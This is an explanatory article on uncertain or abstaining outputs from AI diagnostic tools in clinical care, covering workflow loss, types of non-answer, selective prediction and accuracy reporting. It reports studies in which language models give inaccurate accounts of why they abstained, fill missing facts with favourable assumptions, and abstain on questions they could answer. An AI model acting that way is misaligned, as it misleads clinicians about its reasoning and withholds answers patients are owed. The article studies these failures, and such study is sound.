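# Handling uncertain outputs from AI diagnostic tools in clinical workflows

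## What counts as an uncertain output?

An AI diagnostic tool takes in data about a patient (an image, laboratory values, the text of a medical record) and assesses whether the patient has a particular disease. Some tools can return only "positive" or "negative". Others can also return a label such as "uncertain" or "indeterminate". A non-answer is any case in which the tool returns neither a positive nor a negative result, whatever the reason. An abstention is a non-answer that the tool gives by design, because its evidence or confidence falls short of some standard. An uncertain result is what the clinician sees when the tool abstains.

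Suppose a hospital runs a language model over the notes of every patient in its emergency department to look for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung that can kill within hours. A man of 58 comes in short of breath. His notes mention a swollen calf, but his blood test for clotting has not come back, and the model returns "uncertain". The doctor on the evening shift never opens the field containing this result. Her colleague on the night shift looks for an alert, finds none, and writes "AI screen clear" in the handover, and the man goes home.

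The evening doctor ignored an uncertain result, and the night doctor read one as negative. Reading it as negative is probably more dangerous, because the doctor may then skip a scan they would otherwise have ordered, while ignoring the result leaves the patient roughly where they would have been without the tool.

### How the result disappears

An uncertain output can be lost without anyone deciding to discard it. A database column that accepts only "positive" and "negative" may store a third value as a blank, which looks the same as a test that nobody ran. A worklist that shows only positives drops the uncertain cases along with the negative ones. A discharge summary that lists only findings has no line for an uncertain result, so the next reader assumes there was nothing to report.

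*Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* (Abed, Hergan and colleagues, 2025) provides figures on the worklist problem in radiology. It describes a commercial algorithm at University Hospital Salzburg that highlights positive scans in colour on the radiologist's worklist and adds a pop-up. In a sample from about three weeks of autumn 2021, the algorithm did not analyse 13 of 59 scans. At least two of the 13 showed an embolism, and the number could be higher because the paper's breakdown accounts for only nine of them. The causes were poor image quality, mismatched names or dates, and other technical problems, but nobody systematically recorded which problem affected which scan. Radiologists were reading the scans anyway, and the study did not follow up the patients, so it shows how the failure could occur but documents no actual harm.

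A triage tool can fail to send a notification for several reasons. According to clearance documents from the US medical device regulator, the FDA (2023), the brain-CT program Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma sends a notification only when it detects suspected bleeding. It is cleared for patients aged 22 or over, and its results are not intended to rule anything out. A scan without a notification may therefore be one in which the program found nothing, one from a patient under 22, or one that the program never received. Even when the program has processed a scan, the lack of a notification is limited reassurance, because it detected 82.4% of subdural and epidural haematomas on thicker CT slices and missed the rest.

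### Kinds of non-answer

The word "uncertain" can cover at least eight situations. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The record is complete, but the findings fit both pneumonia and heart failure | A clinician judges the case or orders a different kind of test |
| Missing information | A blood test has not come back | Obtain the result, then run the tool again |
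| Conflicting evidence | One report describes a lung mass; a letter from the same week calls the scan normal | Go back to the original scan and correct the record |
| Outside the tool's scope | A child's scan reaches a tool built for adults | Give usual care without the tool |
| Unreadable input | The patient moved during the scan | Repeat the scan, or have a person read it |
| Safety refusal | A model declines to assess notes that describe an overdose | A clinician takes the case at once; someone reports the refusal |
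| Technical failure | The server returns an error | Usual care now; repair the server and work through the backlog |
| No output at all | The record never reached the tool | Compare the list of patients with the list of results |

Low confidence, missing information and conflicting evidence lead to abstentions in the strict sense. The other rows have little to do with how strong the evidence about the disease is, but a poorly designed interface can label them all with the same word.

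Missing information is common. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* cites a survey of 32 US primary care clinics in which 13.6% of consultations lacked some clinical information. For these patients, the remedy is to get the missing item. When the record is already complete, running the tool again gains nothing, and ordering more tests may only add cost. In *CURE-AI*, Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026) base a framework on this distinction. They propose different responses to the same 20% margin of uncertainty: a request for data when a laboratory value is missing, ordinary care when the cause is biological variation, and human judgment when the stakes are high. The framework is conceptual, and they have not tested it on patients or clinicians.

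An uncertain output would be more useful if it indicated the right remedy. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, object that a single "abstain" option merges patients who need another test with patients who need a doctor. They gave three language models 50 synthetic cases, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its evidence, and had them choose between deciding, asking for one more item of information and deferring to a clinician. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the resulting 200 states. One model, Qwen, asked for more information in half of the cases even when it had all the evidence. The models had no indication of how complete the record was, and the dataset does not specify the best action, so the results do not show which model was right. They do suggest that a clinician should treat "more information needed" as a hint and check the record.

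Cases outside the tool's scope raise a different problem, because staff may not know that the tool has skipped them. The American College of Radiology (ACR), in its *pediatric radiology ai resources*, asks departments whether their radiologists and technologists know that AI is not running on children, and advises them to check children's turnaround times. On a shared worklist, software that moves urgent adult scans forward leaves a child's equally urgent scan waiting behind them, even if it never moves any scan back. A memo from the ACR's paediatric AI workgroup calls this an immediate threat to children's care, though this is a professional warning, not a measurement. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that in March 2026 the group's chair was still asking how triage affects the patients who are not triaged.

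When the input is unreadable, whether a repeat is enough depends on the cause. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) distinguishes a missing result, which nobody recorded, from an uninterpretable one, where the test ran but its result is invalid. If the cause is unrelated to the disease, staff can usually repeat the test. A repeat may not be enough if the disease could be the cause, as when a patient is too breathless to lie still for the scanner.

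A safety refusal depends on the developer's rules and the wording of the request, so more clinical data may not remove it. The closest evidence is *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, a study of how models interpret the words doctors use for risk. The models declined to give a number more often when the wording was anxious or the condition severe. If diagnostic refusals follow the same pattern, they will be more common for the sickest patients.

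Technical failures affect patients whether or not they have disease, and can affect many at once. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, an overloaded graphics processor stopped all AI output for 14 days, during which the hospital acquired 3,610 studies. A single record that never reaches the tool is easier to miss than such an outage because there is no label for anyone to notice. The only way to find it is to check the outputs received against those expected. The trial protocol *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* includes a count of radiographs within the algorithm's intended use that the algorithm did not process.

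Recording the cause is feasible. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* describes an agent for blood cancers that adds a failure reason, such as "no sources" or "LLM synthesis error", to the output's metadata when its searches find nothing usable. However, a clinician will benefit only if the screen displays the reason.

### Selective prediction and its measures

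In selective prediction, a tool shows a prediction only when that prediction meets a set standard of reliability. Coverage is the share of cases the tool answers, and the abstention rate is the remaining share. Selective risk is the share of the tool's answers that are wrong. Deferral goes further than abstention by passing the decision to a named person or role.

To count errors, researchers need a reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether the patient has the disease. In the Salzburg study, the standard was the consensus of two specialist radiologists who had not seen the algorithm's results. For tumours, it is often examination of tissue under a microscope.

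Suppose a tool reads the records of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. It answers on 850 and abstains on 150, so its coverage is 85%. Of the 850, 70 have the disease and the tool misses five of them, so its false negative rate on the cases it answered is 5/70, or about 7%. That rate excludes the other 30 patients with the disease, because the tool abstained on them.

Published accuracy figures often leave out uncertain results. Stahlmann and colleagues cite a finding that 40% of studies of coronary CT angiography excluded such results from the analysis, and warn that leaving out patients with in-between results can make a test look more accurate than it is. A paper's figures may also not match its stated exclusions. Abed and colleagues report that their algorithm found 84.6% of emboli in the first sample, and state that the calculation excludes unanalysed scans. But 84.6% is 11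 out of 13, and 13 is the number of emboli in all 59 scans, including the two the algorithm never analysed.

### How a tool produces an abstention

The oldest method puts two thresholds on a score. The tool returns "negative" below the lower threshold, "positive" above the upper one, and "uncertain" in between. The thresholds follow from the penalty assigned to each outcome. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) gives a simple version in which the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and α, a value between 0 and 1, for an abstention. The tool should then abstain whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds α.

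In medicine, a missed disease and a false alarm are rarely equally harmful. Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 20, a false alarm 2 and an abstention 1, and let *p* be the probability of disease. A negative result then has an expected loss of 20*p*, and a positive result 2(1 − *p*). Abstaining has the lowest expected loss when both exceed 1, which happens when *p* is between 5% and 50%. The uncertain range can therefore be well below the middle of the scale. This calculation assumes that the tool is calibrated, so that, for example, about 30% of patients who score 30% have the disease. The thresholds also depend on the provider. *MoBayes* (2026), which describes a diagnostic dialogue system, treats the confidence threshold as a setting that each provider adjusts to suit its tolerance for risk.

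A language model can instead have "uncertain" among its permitted answers. The prompt that Yang and Wu used defines deferral as a case that "should be transferred to a clinician rather than resolved autonomously". A benchmark on insurance cover for cancer drugs, *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, includes the class "undeterminable". Work that Yang and Wu cite found that offering such an option does not ensure that the model uses it. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes "I don't know", an answer its model learns in training, from a threshold, a rule that the user applies afterwards and can change at will. A service can use both, accepting "I don't know" when the model gives it and deferring any other answer whose confidence is below the threshold.

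Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence, such as "70% sure", and to abstain below a cut-off. The model generates this figure as text, like the rest of its reply. Some tools instead use the probability that the model assigns to its next word. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) caution in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that this probability "is not pre-test probability", which is the chance of disease before a test.

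Disagreement between repeated runs is another sign of uncertainty. If five runs on the same record produce three positives and two negatives, the tool abstains. Kompa and colleagues similarly compared predictions from 1,000 simple statistical models of heart disease, each trained on a different resampling of the same data. The mean predicted risk was 55% for one patient and 65% for another. A rule based on distance from 50% would flag the first patient sooner, but Kompa and colleagues would have sought more information on the second, because the models' estimates for that patient were twice as scattered, with a standard deviation of 15.3 percentage points against 7.6. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

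Finally, a second model can check the first and accept or reject its answer. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) measures such a checker by how much it reduces the number of wrong answers accepted automatically. A checker that rejected everything would score 100%, so the score means little without coverage, the share of answers the checker accepts.

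### What abstention depends on

In the invented example, 30 patients with the disease were among the abstentions. If nobody acts on those results, 35 of the 100 patients with the disease go untreated, so the service has a false negative rate of 35%, although the tool's own rate is 7%. If a clinician reviews all 150 abstentions and finds 27 of the 30, the service's rate falls to 8% with the same tool. The expected loss also changes, because the loss of 1 assigned to abstaining assumed that somebody would look at the patient. If nobody does, abstaining has an expected loss of 20*p*, the same as a negative result.

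*READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, argues that an abstention rate alone cannot show whether a deployment is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to the deferred cases. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues show that their model looks best when it always abstains if it is judged only on the cases it answers. They therefore count every error, whether the model or the doctor made it. Doctors can also get deferred cases wrong, quite apart from how they react to seeing an abstention. On ultrasound images of ovarian tumours, the doctors made more mistakes on the cases where the model was least certain, although they still did better than the model on those cases.

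## Why does a language model answer "uncertain"?

When a language model picks "uncertain" from a list of permitted answers, the choice depends on the patient's record, but also on which model the hospital uses, the other answers the prompt offers, the wording of the question and, to some extent, chance. The answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that something about the patient is unclear, as a clinician would naturally assume. To measure the record's influence, researchers take cases with known answers, remove a piece of information, and count how often the model answers "uncertain".

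### Does the model notice missing information?

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, did this with about 2,000 exam questions. Half came from MedQA, a public set of medical licensing questions, and half from AMBOSS, a private set of questions on clinical reasoning. For each question, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) listed the key facts, picked the one most needed to reach the right answer, and rewrote the question without it. The team posed every question in four versions, with the key fact present or missing and with or without an extra option to abstain. They named the benchmark MedAbstain.

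They tested several sizes of Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma, which anyone can download, and four of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. The table shows how often five of the downloadable models abstained on MedQA questions when the prompt contained no worked examples and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, key fact missing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.2% | 48.9% |
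| Qwen 3 14B | 22.2% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Phi-4 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.6% | 1.0% |

All five models abstained more often when the key fact was missing, but the choice of model affected the abstention rate far more than the missing fact did. Qwen 2.5 7B abstained on 38% of the complete questions, while MedGemma, a version of Gemma adapted to medicine, abstained on 1% of the incomplete ones. A hospital that replaced Qwen with MedGemma could see its abstention rate drop sharply with no change in its patients.

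Abstaining on a complete question can be reasonable, because the model may be unable to answer it. But Qwen 2.5 7B's abstentions were only loosely related to its errors. Without the option to abstain, it answered 54% of the complete questions correctly. With the option, it abstained on 38% of them and answered 38% correctly, a drop of 16 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, it would have answered about 42% of the abstained questions correctly, which is not far below its overall 54%.

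The paper reports an abstention rate of zero for all four GPT models in every version of the questions, including the versions with no option to abstain. The zeros may therefore mean only that the team did not measure the rate for these models.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an option to abstain raises a model's uncertainty more than removing a key fact does. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to set a rule for shortlisting options so that the shortlist includes the right one at least 90% of the time. A longer shortlist means more uncertainty. But an extra option can lengthen the shortlist just by being available. In one setting, GPT-4.1-nano's average shortlist on AMBOSS questions grew by exactly one option, from 5.71 to 6.71. Part of the effect may therefore come from how the method counts options.

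In a small but more direct test, annotators examined 50 of the questions, with answers from Qwen models, and judged whether a human expert would abstain without the key fact. Of the 49 incomplete questions they labelled, they judged abstention appropriate in 38. The models abstained on five of these, a recall of 13%. They also abstained on two questions that a clinician could reasonably have answered, so five of their seven abstentions were appropriate, a precision of 71%.

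The model's precision of 71% is about what random abstention would have achieved, because abstention was appropriate for 78% of the labelled questions. The model abstained on 13% of the questions that called for it and on 18% (two of 11) of those that did not. Seven abstentions are too few to show that it did worse than chance, but there is no sign that it did better.

The design of the test may have encouraged the models to answer. The prompt stated that one option was correct and instructed them to make their "best effort" to select it, but did not explain when to abstain. Guessing also works fairly well in an exam. GPT-4.1 answered 82% of the complete MedQA questions correctly, and 69% with the key fact removed.

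### Filling the gap

Models do better when the prompt defines the uncertain answer. In the insurance benchmark *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, each model's prompt explained when a case is eligible, ineligible or undeterminable. The benchmark's 222 invented cases are based on South Korea's rules for drugs against cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer, and are split equally between the three answers. For example, the rules cover topotecan as a second-line treatment for recurrent cervical cancer. If a case does not state the line of treatment, nobody can tell whether the insurer will pay, so the right answer is "undeterminable".

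The six models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Mini. They recognised between 44.6% (GPT-5.4) and 70.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the undeterminable cases, compared with at least 86.5% of the eligible and ineligible ones. When they missed an undeterminable case, they nearly always called it eligible, as if the missing fact were favourable. This gap-filling accounted for 196 of the models' 235 errors.

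The share of undeterminable cases that the models identified as such ranged from 79% for cervical cancer to 17% for uterine cancer. Uterine cancer has some of the most complicated rules, with up to 11 conditions for one treatment. Complexity does not fully explain the difference, because the ovarian rules have the same average number of conditions and the models identified 64% of the undeterminable ovarian cases. The guideline's layout probably also matters, because models often missed conditions that appeared only in a subheading or a footnote. A model that has missed a condition will not detect that the case lacks the relevant fact.

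Telling the models to verify each condition step by step brought no significant improvement. Machcha and colleagues also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning had little effect on abstention.

These results may not transfer directly to diagnosis, because insurance reviewers treat missing information more strictly than doctors do. If a record mentions no earlier treatment, a doctor may reasonably infer that there was none, but the benchmark treats the omission as missing evidence. Some of the models' errors would therefore be reasonable inferences in a clinic. It is also unclear what a diagnostic model would assume about missing information. For the man with the swollen calf whose clotting test had not come back, a model that assumed a normal result might have returned "negative" and given false reassurance.

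### How the options and wording change the answer

Models can also abstain when they don't need to. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines this mainly with logic puzzles, which state some facts and ask whether a conclusion is true or false. All 1,000 puzzles in the main test had a definite answer. A revised version of the paper covers DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, all from 2026. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

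When the researchers replaced the option "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the irrelevant word almost as often, with differences of at most 6.2 points. One model's output described using "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The models seem to have treated any spare option as a way to abstain.

To test whether the models could have solved these puzzles, the researchers posed them again without the extra option. The models answered 66% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If a model can solve a share *s* of the puzzles and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, so an accuracy of 66% gives *s* ≈ 32%. Under this assumption, the models could have solved about a third of the puzzles they abstained on, and the other two thirds may have been too hard for them.

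Ling and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the models work out the right answer and then replace it with "Unknown" at the last moment, but the evidence for this is weaker. They had a separate program read the models' written reasoning on puzzles they had answered "Unknown" and identify the conclusion it reached. The program found the right conclusion in 40.6% of these puzzles and the wrong one in 37.4%, a difference small enough to be chance.

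The models' abstentions still carried some information. On 600 other puzzles whose facts did not settle the question, the models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time, about two and a half times as often as on the answerable ones. But their reasons for abstaining were unreliable. When asked whether they had abstained because of their own inability or because the puzzle had no answer, they gave the second reason at least 94.6% of the time, although every one of those puzzles had an answer. A hospital should therefore be wary of a tool that displays a model's own account of why a case is uncertain, unless someone can check that account against the record.

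It is unclear how far this applies to diagnosis. The same models abstained on only 0.6% to 2.5% of MedQA questions when "Unknown" was added to the four possible answers. A diagnostic tool that must answer "positive", "negative" or "uncertain" has the format of the logic puzzles but the subject matter of MedQA, and the study did not test that combination. A hospital could test it cheaply by running the tool on records with a known diagnosis, with and without the "uncertain" option.

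Worked examples in the prompt can also change how often a model abstains. In MedAbstain, Qwen 3 14B abstained on 22% of complete MedQA questions with no examples in the prompt, and on 1% with four solved questions. Abstaining was never the right answer in those examples, so the model may have learned from them not to abstain. Examples made little difference on average across all models, but a hospital uses a particular model, and a small edit to the prompt could change that model's abstention rate several-fold.

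The tone of a question is another possible influence. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* reports a March 2025 test in which researchers posed as patients and asked four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) what words such as "rare" or "likely" meant. Anxious wording multiplied the odds of an abstention by 4.6, and a severe condition multiplied them by 3.3.

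In these abstentions, however, the chatbot gave no number but may still have explained the word helpfully in other terms, and it was not withholding a diagnosis. It could even be tactful not to put a number on "rare" for a frightened patient, though the researchers point out that patients tend to prefer numbers.

The same study shows that instructions affect whether a chatbot gives a number. ChatGPT-4o gave none in 93.5% of its replies to ordinary questions. The researchers then changed the system message, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's question, to require a single figure, and used the resulting numbers for the rest of their analysis. For 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word, the number shifted with anxious wording or severity. Requiring a number therefore did not remove the influence of wording, which now affected the number given rather than whether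 the chatbot gave one.

### Does the answer change between runs?

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same record can produce "uncertain" on one run and "negative" on the next. When a model abstained on an answerable puzzle, Ling and colleagues ran the puzzle three more times. The model abstained all three times on 66% of these puzzles and gave a definite answer at least once on the rest.

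Both results limit the use of repetition as a check. Two thirds of these unnecessary abstentions were stable, so repeated "uncertain" answers don't establish that a case is hard. Where the answer does vary, re-running the model until it gives a definite result will eventually remove the warning. If a model returns "uncertain" on 70% of runs for a patient, the chance of at least one definite answer in three runs is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. This is one reason written guidance needs a rule on re-running the model.

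The insurance benchmark found more stable results. Each model answered every case three times, and its overall accuracy varied little, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points. The three runs produced three different answers in only one of 1,332 combinations of model and case. But overall accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, for example when one patient's answer goes from right to wrong and another's from wrong to right.

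Reducing the randomness of a model's answers does not eliminate unnecessary abstentions. Developers control randomness with a setting called temperature, and at zero the model chooses its most probable words. In the logic puzzles, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased abstention by at most 7.4 points. The main test used a temperature of zero wherever the model allowed it, and the abstention rate was still 34.5%. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable, including the unnecessary abstentions.

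### Why "ask" and "defer" need separate labels

In their October 2026 study, Yang and Wu let models ask for information or defer to a clinician instead of simply abstaining. Their 50 cases came from DDXPlus, a dataset of invented patients with known diagnoses, and covered 49 diseases.

At each of the four levels of evidence, the model saw the patient's age and sex, the findings revealed so far and a list of possible diagnoses. It then chose to decide, defer or ask. If it decided, it named a diagnosis. If it deferred, the case ended. If it asked, it picked one question from a list of those still open, got the answer from the patient's file, and then had to decide or defer. The list of questions appeared only after the model chose to ask, because showing it earlier would have revealed that information was missing.

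The three models behaved very differently on the same 200 combinations of case and evidence:

| Model | Decide | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

Some of the difference may come from the settings, since GPT ran with its reasoning switched off while Qwen and Gemini ran with their providers' defaults. Even so, a single "uncertain" label would hide the different kinds of follow-up these models need. Four fifths of Qwen's non-answers were requests for information, while more than half of GPT's were referrals to a clinician. A hospital using Qwen would mostly need somebody to chase results, and one using GPT would need more of its doctors' time. Gemini deferred only three times in 200, so it would rarely refer difficult cases to a doctor.

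Qwen used the "ask" label, which requests more information, on 25 of the 50 complete cases, Gemini on three and GPT on one. In a hospital, those patients could wait for data that do not exist, so a request that nobody can fulfil should become a deferral. The tool should also name the item requested, so that staff can check whether the record already contains it.

Qwen's requests for more information depended partly on the options it was given. When Yang and Wu gave it the same 50 complete cases with only two choices, to decide or abstain, it decided in 44 and abstained in six. It therefore gave a diagnosis in at least 19 of the 25 cases where it had previously requested more information, even though the evidence was the same.

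The extra caution reduced Qwen's wrong diagnoses on the complete cases from nine with two options to two with three options. Over all 200 states, though, wrong diagnoses fell only from 32 to 30, while correct ones fell from 105 to 78. The value of this trade depends on what the clinician does with the cases Qwen no longer decides, which the study did not test.

Qwen also wasn't clearly good at choosing what information to request. In 105 cases it requested something that was in the file, and the researchers compared the effect of giving it that item with the effect of giving it one picked at random. Qwen diagnosed 43.8% of cases correctly with its own choice and 38.1% with the random item, a difference that could be chance. It also seemed more likely to give a diagnosis with its own choice (67.6% of cases against 57.1%), but this result was inconclusive too. When it did give a diagnosis,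 it was right about two thirds of the time with either item. The study could have missed a modest benefit because it used only one random draw for each request, and in 24 cases the draw matched Qwen's choice.

### Can training help?

Ling and colleagues trace much of the unnecessary abstention to instruction tuning, the stage of training in which developers show a model examples of good responses. In the smaller Gemma 4 models, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and unnecessary abstention. In the two largest, it still raised accuracy but made much less difference to unnecessary abstention. The researchers suggest that the training examples mix up two reasons for answering "unknown": the facts do not settle the question, or the question is too hard for the model. If both kinds of example receive the same reward, the model cannot learn to tell them apart.

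*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* introduces ConfiDx, a model meant to recognise when a patient's notes do not contain enough evidence for a firm diagnosis, and to explain why. Its developers took openly available language models and trained them further with diagnostic criteria and annotated cases of varying ambiguity. They report that ConfiDx did both well on real clinical data.

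This approach fits the evidence above better than adding an "uncertain" option, because a clinician can check a named missing criterion against the record. It probably works best for diseases with agreed written criteria. It may help less when the record is complete and the findings fit two diseases equally well, because the model then has no missing item to name. A hospital would also need to test such a model on its own notes, because staff at different hospitals leave out different things.

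### What a definite answer shows

Most research measures how many uncertain cases a model catches. A clinician, however, sees the model's answer and has to judge from it whether the case is uncertain. The published counts from the reimbursement benchmark show how reliable a guide the answer is. Across the six models, 267 answers were "undeterminable", and 248 of them (93%) were right. The models also gave between 620 and 640 "eligible" answers, and 188 of those (about 30%) were for cases that lacked a fact the rules required.

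In that test, "undeterminable" deserved more trust than "eligible". A third of the cases were undeterminable by design, so a service with mostly complete records would see fewer unfounded definite answers. The logic puzzles showed the opposite weakness, with many abstentions on questions that had an answer. An "uncertain" output is therefore a reason to check the record, though it may be a false alarm. A "positive" or "negative" does not establish that the model had the information it needed. When a diagnosis depends on a particular test, having ordinary software check for the result before the model runs is safer than relying on the model to detect that it is missing.

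## What does an uncertain result say about the patient?

A patient with an uncertain result still has some chance of disease, and a hospital can estimate that chance by counting. Suppose, with new invented figures, that a tool assesses 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease:

| Result | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 70 | 45 |
| Uncertain | 20 | 135 |
| Negative | 10 | 720 |

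Of the 155 patients with an uncertain result, 20 (12.9%) have the disease. Of the 730 with a negative result, 10 (1.4%) have it. A patient with an uncertain result is therefore about nine times as likely to have the disease as one with a negative result. Every patient had a 10% chance of disease before the tool ran, so an uncertain result raises the chance slightly, while a negative result lowers it a lot.

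The likelihood ratio measures this shift. It is the rate of a given result among people with the disease divided by its rate among people without it. The tool returns "uncertain" for 20% of people with the disease and 15% of those without, so the ratio for an uncertain result is 0.20/0.15, or 1.33. For a negative result it is 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. A ratio of 1 would leave the chance of disease unchanged.

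To apply the ratio, a doctor converts the starting chance into odds, multiplies, and converts back. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.33 gives 0.148, and 0.148/1.148 is 12.9%, the same answer as the count.

The calculation also works from other starting probabilities. Suppose the doctor treating the man with the swollen calf puts his chance of pulmonary embolism at 30%, and the hospital's model has the ratios above. An uncertain result raises that chance to about 36%. A doctor who mistakes the result for a negative one will put the chance at about 5% and may well cancel the scan. These figures are rough because the model used the same notes as the doctor, so the doctor's 30% may already reflect whatever led the model to abstain.

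Reading "uncertain" as "negative" triples the number of cases the service misses. If clinicians investigate all 155 uncertain cases and find the disease in all 20 patients who have it, the service misses only the 10 patients who have the disease but got a negative result. If clinicians treat the uncertain cases as negative, it misses all 30. Nobody may notice, because 30 of the 885 patients with an uncertain or negative result have the disease, and a 3.4% chance looks fairly reassuring.

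### How accuracy figures hide uncertain cases

Studies usually summarise a test by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. Both measures assume that every result is one or the other, so the researchers have to decide what to do with the 155 uncertain cases. In the invented example, the choice changes the figures considerably:

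| Uncertain results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 70/80 = 87.5% | 720/765 = 94.1% |
| Counted as negative | 70/100 = 70% | 855/900 = 95% |
| Counted as positive | 90/100 = 90% | 720/900 = 80% |

Leaving out the uncertain cases makes the tool look good on both sensitivity (87.5%) and specificity (94.1%), but a hospital can't achieve both advertised figures by investigating every uncertain case or by treating them all as negative. Investigating them all gives a sensitivity of 90% but sends 135 healthy people for further tests. Treating them all as negative avoids those tests but finds only 70% of patients with the disease.

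*Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) advises researchers to analyse a test as clinicians will use it. Its main example is CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer. Among 148 patients with cancer, the scan was positive in 130, inconclusive in 10 and negative in eight. Among 599 without cancer, it was positive in one, inconclusive in 101 and negative in 497.

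With the inconclusive scans left out, sensitivity is 94% and specificity rounds to 100%. Shinkins and colleagues argue for counting them as positive, because these patients would still need a camera examination of the bladder. Sensitivity then hardly changes, at 95%, but specificity falls to 83%, and the share of positive results that are correct falls from 99% to 58%. Anyone who checked only sensitivity would not notice the effect of leaving these scans out. A clinic that read them as negative would miss 18 cancers instead of eight.

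Researchers can also leave the uncertain results out and report how many there were. Shinkins and colleagues describe two figures for doing this. "Test yield" is the share of results included in the calculation, which for an AI tool is its coverage. "Effectiveness" is the share of all results, including inconclusive ones, that are correct. For CT urography, the yield is 85% and the effectiveness is 84%, while 99% of the conclusive results are correct. However, readers may skip an unfamiliar statistic and look only at sensitivity and specificity, as reviews that pool several studies usually do.

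Designers of language model benchmarks face the same choice. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, tested how well seven models diagnosed 1,035 cases and whether they kept to their diagnosis after receiving bad advice. Their main accuracy figure counts an explicit abstention as incorrect. Under that rule, the invented tool would score 79%, the same as a tool that gave a wrong answer in all 155 uncertain cases. These tools are very different for a patient, because an abstention at least gives the doctor a reason to look again. When a model abandoned a correct diagnosis, Fang and colleagues did record separately whether it switched to a wrong one or abstained.

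### The case for a third row

All these figures come from the same six counts, so readers can calculate whichever figure fits their clinic if a paper reports the counts. In 1987, Simel and colleagues proposed a table of these counts, with a third row for results that are neither positive nor negative. According to Shinkins and colleagues, that row included uninterpretable, intermediate and indeterminate results. An intermediate result has a likelihood ratio between those of a positive and a negative result. An indeterminate result has a ratio of about 1, so it adds no information.

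Shinkins and colleagues would keep uninterpretable results, such as those from a contaminated urine sample, out of the table and report them separately with their causes, because they are not valid measurements. Intermediate results are valid. In one study of breathless patients, a blood level of the hormone BNP below 167 ng/L suggested that the patient did not have heart failure, a level above 462 ng/L suggested that they did, and anything in between was inconclusive. A patient with an inconclusive level of 300 ng/L would probably get about the same result if tested again.

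This rule would include an AI tool's low-confidence abstentions in the table and exclude server errors. An abstention caused by a pending blood test is harder to place, because the tool worked as designed but may give a different result if it is run again later. It probably belongs in the table, with abstentions counted separately by reason, because the clinician sees the same word "uncertain" whether the tool had low confidence or was missing a test result.

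Uninterpretable results can still carry information about the disease. Shinkins and colleagues cite a study of heart ultrasound in which image readability was related to the weight of the aortic valve, which rises with calcium deposits. They therefore ask authors to break down uninterpretable results by disease status too.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* supports the three-row table and recommends a cautious rule for calculating sensitivity and specificity from it. Every uncertain result counts as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. The paper calls this rule "intention to diagnose" and draws on a meta-analysis of heart CT studies by Schuetz and colleagues. If the reference standard can also be inconclusive, the table gets a third column.

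For the invented tool, the rule gives a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. The rule prevents developers from improving their figures by abstaining on hard cases. But no single policy produces both numbers, because sensitivity is 70% when clinicians dismiss every uncertain case and specificity is 80% when they investigate every one. Stahlmann and colleagues cite work showing that the rule can bias accuracy estimates substantially. The rule is useful as a lower bound, but a hospital that knows how its staff handle uncertain results can calculate more accurate figures from the table.

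### What the reporting rules require

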